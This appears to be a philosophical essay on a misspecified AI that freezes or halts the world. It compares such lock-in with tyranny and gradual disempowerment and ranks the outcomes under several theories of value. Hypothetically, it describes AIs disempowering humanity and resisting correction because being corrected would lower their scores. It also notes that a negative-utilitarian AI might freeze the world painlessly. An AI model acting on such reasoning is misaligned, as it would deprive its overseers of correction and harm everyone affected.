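MacAskill roughly estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would rebuild civilisation while the Earth remained habitable. If none did, he puts the chance of aliens eventually settling this part of the cosmos at about 50%. If both chances were exactly 50%, extinction would leave the region without a civilisation 25% of the time.

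A physical freeze raises this to 50%, because it rules out a successor species on Earth. If the AI also kept aliens out, the figure could approach 100%. These three figures are one philosopher's rough guesses, but their order does not depend on the exact values.

MacAskill also expects an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. An AI whose only aim was to keep things still would be an exception. It would need machines to maintain the freeze, but new cities and new kinds of AI would add to its penalty.

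The paperclip AI has to build factories, launch spacecraft and keep expanding to get as much matter as possible, but once it has used everything within reach, its universe might be nearly as still as a frozen one. An AI penalised only for changes on Earth could leave other stars alone, apart from those it needed for defence or energy. It might also keep people intact in suspension, whereas the paperclip AI would use their atoms.

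In the comment on Clarke's post that mentioned freezing the Earth into ice, Donald Hobson imagined a world with both kinds of AI, where the weather forecasters compete with AI stock traders that want to fill the universe with microscopic stock markets. He thought people would die in the crossfire if the AIs fought, and that if they cooperated, they would fill the universe with a mixture of what each wanted. One possible bargain would leave the Earth frozen and give the stock traders the rest of space.

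### Plateaus, dictators and fixed values

A technological plateau can look just like halted development to the people living through it, but nobody has to enforce a plateau. Progress may have stopped because research became too expensive or people lost interest, so a single breakthrough could restart it. In halted development, the AI would find and suppress that breakthrough.

Stable totalitarianism does involve enforcement, but past regimes have depended on people. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), who argues that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. He also argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system when they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. An AI that halted development worldwide would not die of old age, and its subjects would have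 no freer country to compare with their own.

But ageing may matter less than Caplan's account implies. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and his co-authors, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Rebellions and coups would still remove most dictators, but they would be less of a threat to an AI with machines that obeyed it.

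A dictator also has more freedom to relent than an AI does. MacAskill notes that a dictator might later give up power or rethink his values, but doubts that many would, because dictators never have to listen to opposing views. An AI with a fixed penalty for change might understand every argument against the freeze and still have no reason to end it.

*What is lock-in?* describes how Ord divides permanent dystopias according to who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants the world they live in, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In a desired dystopia, people want their world but are mistaken about how good it is. Halted development under a misspecified AI fits none of these well at first, because no human group wants it and people could coordinate perfectly and still lose to the AI. It could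 become a desired dystopia if the AI shaped later generations to approve of it. MacAskill thinks a dictator with advanced technology would probably do something similar, and would then have little need to watch the population.

A world with locked-in values can still change a great deal. Suppose a religious movement gains permanent control and wants to build temples around every star. It would have to develop new technology and travel for millions of years, all while keeping the same faith. An AI that halted only technology might instead let people convert to new religions every century, as long as they kept the same tools.

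### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AIs did this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people.

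People might at first be rich but have little influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet their basic needs, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

Gradual disempowerment looks like the opposite of a freeze, because the economy keeps growing and changing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. The causes also differ. A freeze comes from one AI, or one group of AIs, with a goal that its developers could in principle have corrected. Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks, because it results from competition between firms and between states. Switching off any one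 AI would therefore not help.

A gradual loss of human influence could still end in halted development. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI-run administration would appeal to states that value stability and control above other things. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or consent might decide that new ideas were a risk with no benefit. Society would then stop changing after people had already lost their influence.

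### Stasis that people choose

Some people have proposed halting part of human progress on purpose. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny" to protect humanity from dangerous technology. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he wondered whether this might be the best way to reach a Singularity that reflected human values. He used "Singularity" to mean a transformation of the world by AI far more intelligent than people.

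Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers. It would either prevent a Singularity forever or delay one until people understood how to bring it about safely. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Goertzel wanted the AI to reinterpret its goals when people asked it to, block any technology that would hinder it, and hand control to another AI at a set time.

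The physicist Max Tegmark described a narrower design in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). His "gatekeeper" is a superintelligent AI whose goal is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, while interfering as little as necessary. People could have robots almost as clever as themselves, but some technologies would stay out of reach forever. The gatekeeper is a kind of low-impact AI, so its designers would have to choose a baseline for measuring interference. If they chose the world's starting state, the gatekeeper would have a reason to stop far more than AI research.

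The owners of a superintelligence might also want to keep society as it is for their own benefit. Someone who is very rich may have little to gain from further change and a lot to lose. Suppose an owner's satisfaction equals the number of zeros in her fortune, so that a trillion dollars scores 12 and ten trillion scores 13. She has a trillion now, and change would either raise that to ten trillion or, with probability *p*, leave her with nothing and a score of 0. She prefers no change if 13(1 − *p*) is less than 12, which is when *p* is above about 7.7%.

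MacAskill gives a further reason to expect this. If medicine allowed rulers to live indefinitely, even purely selfish ones would invest in keeping power because they could enjoy it for much longer. Finnveden and his co-authors add that AI could speed up wars and political upheavals until a person lived through several in a year. Leaders who only wanted to live out their own lives might then make society far more stable than it is now. But some owners would want new medicines, entertainment or territory, and competition might force them to keep developing. Owners are therefore more likely to protect their position than to stop every kind of change.

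A chosen halt differs from one caused by a misspecified objective because somebody wanted it. The designers of a nanny AI that stops people from building dangerous machines would recognise the result as what they asked for, while the engineers who wanted a pink car would be horrified by a frozen street. Chosen halts are also likely to be limited in scope, since the people who choose them, whether a frightened public or a selfish billionaire, want to stay alive.

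The difference is smaller if the design goes wrong. According to LessWrong, the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in making a friendly superintelligence. The instruction to block technology that would hinder the nanny illustrates the difficulty. Encryption could hide people from its surveillance, and better batteries could power weapons against it, so a nanny that interpreted the instruction strictly might stop nearly all invention and halt development by accident.

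### How a temporary halt could become permanent

Under Goertzel's idea, the halt would last until people knew how to create a safe superintelligence. To learn this, researchers might have to build and test powerful AIs, which the nanny exists to prevent. If it allowed too little research, they would never learn enough to end the halt. A fixed end date avoids this problem, but the halt would then end whether or not anyone was ready.

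The people in charge might also keep extending it. MacAskill describes a process he calls *lock-in escape velocity*, in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Suppose the terms keep doubling in length and the government has a 5% chance of losing power in each. After ten terms, or 10,230 years, it has about a 60% chance of still being in charge. If the risk halves with each term instead of staying at 5%, the government has about a 90% chance of never losing power.

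Finnveden and his co-authors explain why this would be easier than creating a permanent regime at the outset. The government can spread the cost and develop the technology over time, and it doesn't need to decide at the start what to preserve. Once it has paid for worldwide surveillance and loyal security forces to get through one dangerous decade, keeping them for another decade may cost little.

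MacAskill himself hopes for a pause of this kind. In *What We Owe the Future*, he imagines a *long reflection*, in which people spend perhaps many centuries in safety working out what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him as writing that removing the risk of value lock-in altogether would be better than locking in open-minded values. But he also acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in.

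The economist Robin Hanson thinks this underestimates the danger. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that any central power strong enough to protect a long reflection and restrain competition between nations might itself make values permanent. He also doubts that an immortal ruler would have stable values, since companies, cities and computer programs have no fixed lifespan and still change a great deal.

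Hanson's two points support different conclusions. If long-lived institutions tend to change, a temporary halt is less likely to last. But past institutions had no AI that could check each new decision against the founders' intentions, and a nanny would have one. Giving different groups control over the surveillance, the security forces and the decision to continue could reduce the risk, because no one group could extend the halt alone.

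### Five factors that lead to lock-in

In a post, Clarke asks how a future run largely by AIs with easily measured goals could become permanent, even though nobody intended it. Clarke identifies five factors that could keep people from correcting the mistake.

The first is *short-term incentives*. In nineteenth-century New Zealand, each Māori tribe had reason to trade land for British guns, because tribes without guns were vulnerable to those that had them. But collectively, the tribes lost much of their control over the country's future. A physical freeze gives nobody even a short-term advantage, but a city might well adopt an AI that promised fewer accidents, and might fall behind its rivals if it refused. In an example from Clarke that comes close to a temporary halt, an AI meant to minimise short-term deaths might recommend a complete lockdown during a pandemic, even if the damage to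 people's mental health and livelihoods eventually caused more deaths than the lockdown prevented.

*Regulatory capture*, in which powerful people block reforms that would hurt them, follows a similar pattern. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 as regulators considered new rules. Established companies might lobby just as hard for an AI that kept new competitors out of the market, but none would lobby for one that also halted the natural world, including the oceans.

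The third factor is *genuine ambiguity* about whether anything is wrong. If an AI halted development while crime and accidents fell, its supporters could point to the figures, and its critics would have to argue for discoveries that nobody had made. A suspension might cause some disagreement beforehand, especially among seriously ill people who hoped for a future cure. There would be little doubt that something was wrong with a physical freeze.

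*Dependency* makes a mistake harder to reverse. Clarke compares AI with electricity, which people would struggle to give up even if they learned that it would make the future worse. People who had lived under halted development for centuries might still know how to farm and build, but few would know how to do original research. People in suspension would depend completely on the equipment and would die if it stopped.

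The last factor is *opposition* from the AIs themselves, which might resist correction because being corrected would lower their scores. This applies strongly to an AI penalised for change, because change would resume as soon as people switched it off.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that two of the five factors, dependency and opposition, were the main reasons he expected lock-in. A misspecified AI with enough power could cause a physical freeze through opposition alone. Halted development could involve all five factors, so it could take hold gradually and with public support.

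Clarke mentions a route to lock-in that is missing from the list. Climate change can become permanent through physical changes that nobody can reverse, even if everyone agrees to try. A physical freeze would be permanent in the same way, because thawing the oceans would not revive the people it had killed.

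## How bad a frozen world would be on different theories of value

How bad a frozen world would be depends partly on whose losses count. A permanent physical freeze would cut short the lives of everyone now alive and prevent any new ones. It would ruin much that people value apart from their own welfare, but it would also end suffering. Philosophers disagree widely about how to weigh these effects, mostly in work on extinction, having children and replacing old things with better ones.

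### Counting every future life

On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare overall, no matter who has it or when they live. On this view, the loss from a permanent freeze includes every good life that people would have lived after it began.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated that the future holds at least 100 trillion lives even if people never leave the Earth. He assumed that people will survive for another million years, with 11 billion lives per century, which is the population the United Nations expects in 2100. He based the million years on how long other mammal species have lasted and how rarely natural disasters cause mass extinctions. People might destroy themselves much sooner, but they might also learn to protect themselves for hundreds of millions of years, so he treats a million as cautious. On these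 figures, nearly 14,000 people would never be born for each person alive when the freeze began.

Newberry's estimate rises to about 10³⁰ lives, a figure he calls more speculative, once he includes the chances that people will settle other planets and that conscious digital minds will exist. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses 10²⁴ as its main estimate. Such numbers depend mostly on the largest scenarios, since even a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill repeated their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ lives so that their case would not depend entirely on small chances of enormous futures.

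On these figures, a freeze would be terrible only if future lives are good on average, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. If those lives contained more misery than happiness, the total view would favour a freeze. The figures also include only human lives and their equivalents. A physical freeze would end the lives of wild animals too, which would add to the loss only if those lives are good on balance, and that is very hard to judge.

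Few people reason this way in everyday life. The philosopher John Broome notes that safer roads save lives and so lead to many more descendants, whose combined welfare far exceeds that of the people saved. Yet people ignore these descendants when they judge what safer roads are worth. Broome spent years arguing against neutrality about adding lives to the world, but admits that he still finds it intuitive.

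### What people alive now would lose

In 1967 the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that there is reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. Frick's (2014) dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, takes its title from this idea. It defends the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that people have strong reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a life just because it would be happy.

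Views of this kind are called *person-affecting*. In their simplest form, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. A freeze then does no harm to the 100 trillion people in Newberry's estimate, because none of them will ever exist. The loss falls on people now alive. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, they lose

8 billion × 40 years = 320 billion years of life.

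Newberry's Earth-bound future contains about 11 quadrillion years of life, some 34,000 times the 320 billion years that people would lose. Even so, that loss would be far greater than any disaster in history has caused. If a medical advance would otherwise have given everyone another 20 years, the loss would rise to 480 billion years.

Frick explains the asymmetry by arguing that reasons to benefit people are conditional on those people existing. He compares having children with making promises. Someone who makes a promise has reason to keep it, but nobody has reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this more plausible than earlier explanations but criticise it. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when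 he contrasts reasons that concern people with reasons that concern states of the world. If these critics are right, it is harder to justify leaving the unborn out when judging how bad a frozen world would be.

### Whether suspension is as bad as death

The 320-billion-year figure applies to permanent suspension as well as to a physical freeze, though suspended people have not obviously died. The philosopher Fred Feldman argued in *Confrontations with the Reaper* (1992) that a creature in suspended animation has stopped living but is not dead, because it may live again. This classifies suspension without establishing how bad it is.

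Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) is the best-known statement of the *deprivation account*. Nagel argues that death is bad for a person because of the life she would otherwise have had, not because being dead is unpleasant. He describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man feels no distress but has suffered a grave misfortune because of what he has lost. The same could be said of a suspended person.

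Nagel also thought that if people could be frozen without shortening their conscious lives, it would be inappropriate to pity them for the time they spent frozen. He thought almost everyone would be indifferent between dying at once and falling into a coma that ended in death twenty years later. On his account, a suspension that is certain to end deprives a person only of what she misses while the world moves on, and one that never ends is as bad for her as death. If she has 40 years left and a 25% chance of waking to live them, her expected loss is 30 years, or 240 billion years in total for eight billion people like her.

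Philosophers who defend cryonics usually have dying patients in mind, who have less to lose from suspension than healthy people do. Suppose suspension gives a person a 5% chance of 40 more years, or two years on average. Someone with a month to live gains by accepting it, while someone with 40 healthy years ahead loses 38 years on average. The philosophers Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg argued in 2017 that suspending a terminally ill patient before death differs ethically from euthanasia because the aim is to extend the patient's life. This argument would not apply to an AI that suspended the whole world, since most people would not be dying and none would have agreed to it.

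Worldwide suspension would be better for people than cryonics in one respect. If everyone sleeps and wakes together, each person still has most of the people they knew, whereas a cryonics patient who wakes after 300 years has lost her friends and family and may not understand the language.

Epicurus denied that death is bad for the person who dies, because once she is dead there is nobody left to be harmed. This is a standard objection to the deprivation account. It has less force when applied to suspension, because a suspended person arguably still exists. Permanent suspension may therefore be easier to describe as a misfortune than death, even if the loss is the same. An Epicurean who thinks that only bad experiences can harm people would still consider neither bad.

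### Whether humanity's survival matters in itself

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity never goes extinct. Extinction seems different because nobody is left alive afterwards. Some philosophers think this matters because of the happy lives that would have followed. Others hold that humanity is valuable in its own right, so people should want it to continue, as they might want a language or a species to continue.

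Thorstad mentions Frick's work, along with Narveson's, as a possible ground for denying that a future without humanity would be catastrophic, but Frick does not draw that conclusion. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) considers the idea that sustaining humanity is the right response to its value. Frick had defended this idea in his dissertation, where he set out to show that someone can accept the asymmetry and still want humanity to last as long as possible.

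James Lenman objected that a larger population of white rhinos isn't obviously better than a smaller one, so it is unclear why more generations of rhinos should be better than fewer. Frick answers that Lenman treats value only as something to maximise. A person can want Aboriginal culture in Australia to survive without wanting it to have as many members as possible.

A physical freeze destroys humanity, so on Frick's account it is very bad even apart from the lives it cuts short. It is less clear how bad suspension would be. Frick imagines that each generation of humans lays eggs and vanishes before they hatch. The species survives, but without the bonds between parents and children, the traditions and the sense of history that help make humanity valuable. Suspended people, by contrast, would keep their memories and their ties to one another, but couldn't act on them. Frick's list of what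 makes humanity valuable is mostly capacities, such as those for language, moral thought and art. Suspension preserves humanity's value if having these capacities is enough, but preserves only a chance that the value will return if people have to use them.

### Giving priority to suffering

On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. On the strictest of these, *negative utilitarianism*, only suffering matters. A world without experience contains no suffering, so once a physical freeze is complete, no other world can be better. Human extinction would be worse, because wild animals would go on dying of hunger, disease and injury, and another intelligent species might evolve and suffer too.

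David Benatar reached a related conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argued that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, an empty world has an advantage over an inhabited one and no disadvantage. But Benatar also thinks death harms the person who dies. He would like humanity to die out by no longer having children, and he would consider it wrong for an AI to kill everyone.

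The procreation asymmetry can also favour a frozen world. Nearly every life contains some suffering, so if future people's suffering counts against creating them and their happiness counts for nothing, even a happy future looks worse than a frozen one once enough generations have lived in it. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, tries to avoid this by distinguishing two kinds of reason. A future person's suffering can require people not to create her, while her happiness can make creating her permissible but never required. This usually makes having children acceptable, but it still doesn't require anyone to prevent a freeze for the sake of the happy people who would have lived later.

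The standard objection to negative utilitarianism dates from 1958, when the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. A negative utilitarian ruler would apparently have a duty to use it, and an AI that could freeze the world painlessly would be in the same position. Some defenders accept the conclusion in principle but reply that any real attempt would probably fail and cause terrible suffering. That reply is weak against an AI that is certain to succeed. Others add rules against killing, so an empty world can be the best outcome even though nobody is allowed to bring it about.

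A less extreme view counts happiness too, but gives it less weight than suffering. Suppose people experience ten hours of happiness for every hour of equally intense suffering. A freeze is then better than ordinary life only if an hour of suffering counts more than ten times as much as an hour of happiness. The answer also depends on how common extreme suffering is, because someone might think that no amount of ordinary pleasure can make up for an hour of torture.

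How the AI brought about the freeze would also matter. If it blocked the sunlight, billions of people would starve. A negative utilitarian could reply that the famine would end within a few years, while ordinary suffering might have continued for millions of years. A frozen humanity also could not help any creatures that might be suffering elsewhere in the universe, though people who spread to other planets might take suffering with them.

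### Keeping what is valuable

An AI that holds the world still might seem perfectly conservative. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when people could replace it with something more valuable. Suppose engineers offer to replace a village's old stone bridge with a more beautiful one. A villager might value the old bridge as the particular thing it is, so a better one would be no substitute. She might also value it for her connection with it, perhaps because her grandfather built it. Cohen added, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given.

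This case for keeping valuable things doesn't support a freeze, because many of them are activities or depend on activities. If an AI froze a choir in the middle of a song, it might preserve the singers, but the song would be over. Frick credits Christine Korsgaard with the point that some valuable things, such as concerts, cannot last. The right response to these is to savour them while they happen. Friendships and languages can last, but only if people keep talking to each other. An AI that silenced every speaker to preserve a language would destroy most of what made the language worth preserving.

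Cohen's bias is also limited to things that have value, whereas an AI with a starting-state baseline would preserve a prison as carefully as a cathedral. According to a review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the bias isn't absolute, so a large enough improvement can outweigh it. An AI that stopped every river and conversation to improve its score would also not be accepting things as given.

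Whether anything in a frozen world would still be worth keeping depends on what justifies the conservative bias. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on people's attachments, which are painful to break. A physical freeze would leave nobody to feel attached to anything, so this reason would disappear. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, favours *object-affecting* conservatism, which suggests that what happens to a valuable object can matter for the object's own sake. A painting might then be worth protecting even after its last admirer had died. Neither account would justify giving up a living city to preserve a gallery.

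### How the ranking changes

Each entry in the table ranks four permanent outcomes from best to worst: a painless physical freeze, painless human extinction, a mild tyranny and a harsh tyranny. In the mild tyranny, people have little freedom and one in ten has a life not worth living, but most are glad to be alive. In the harsh tyranny, nearly everyone has a life not worth living.

| Theory | With a mild tyranny | With a harsh tyranny |
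|---|---|---|
| Total view | Tyranny, extinction, freeze | Extinction, freeze, tyranny |
| Only people now alive count | Tyranny, then extinction and freeze equal | Extinction and freeze equal, then tyranny |
| Future suffering counts, future happiness does not | Freeze, extinction, tyranny | Freeze, extinction, tyranny |
| Negative utilitarianism | Freeze, extinction, tyranny | Freeze, extinction, tyranny |
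| Humanity's own value | Tyranny, then extinction and freeze equal | Probably extinction and freeze equal, then tyranny |
| Cohen's conservatism | Tyranny, extinction, freeze | Depends on how much misery can outweigh the value of what survives |

The ranking of extinction and a freeze differs between theories of value because of what might happen after humans are gone. On the total view, extinction is better than a freeze if another species might evolve and live well, but that possibility makes extinction worse for someone who counts only suffering. Cohen's bias favours extinction because other species and many works of art would survive, at least for a time.

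The mild tyranny moves from first place to last on the theory that counts future people's suffering but not their happiness. Suppose the eight billion people now alive would each live another 40 years under the tyranny, nine in ten with good lives and one in ten with lives as bad as the others' are good. They would have 288 billion good years and 32 billion bad years, a net gain of 256 billion over a freeze. If the population stayed the same, later generations would add 0.8 billion bad years every year, and their good years would not count. After about 320 years, the added bad years would cancel the gain, so a freeze would be better than any mild tyranny that lasted much longer.

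The harsh tyranny ranks last on most of the theories. Frick allows that if conditions became so bleak that future lives were not worth living, this would outweigh or remove the reason to keep humanity going.

Suspension would be better than a physical freeze if it would be good for people to wake up. If waking them would only restart their suffering, a negative utilitarian would prefer the physical freeze because it is more final.

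### Halted development

Halted development has to be judged separately because people go on living. On the total view, it is an enormous loss if people would otherwise have settled space, but it could be an improvement if they would have stayed on Earth. An AI that kept eight billion people per century safe for a billion years would allow 8 × 10¹⁶ lives, more than 700 times Newberry's estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth.

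If only people now alive count, the loss is whatever they would have gained from progress. An AI that blocked a cure worth ten healthy years to each of them would deprive them of 80 billion healthy years, a quarter of what they would lose in a freeze. Later generations raise a puzzle that Derek Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. By blocking new technology, the AI would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed otherwise. The AI would not have made any of these people worse off, provided their lives were worth living. Frick and Pummer both designed their theories to avoid the conclusion that the AI therefore did nothing wrong. On Pummer's view, people can have a duty to make future lives better, even if this changes who will live them.

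A negative utilitarian would probably rank halted development below a freeze, because halted development would preserve today's diseases and block better treatments for pain. They might still prefer it to an ordinary future in which people spread suffering to other planets.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do gets its meaning from the expectation that others will live after them. He mentions cancer research, whose benefits lie largely in the future, and traditions, which people want to hand on. An AI that halted technology would end the research but might leave the traditions alone. People could still sing their grandparents' songs and teach them to their children, but they could not write new songs if the AI counted those as a deviation too.
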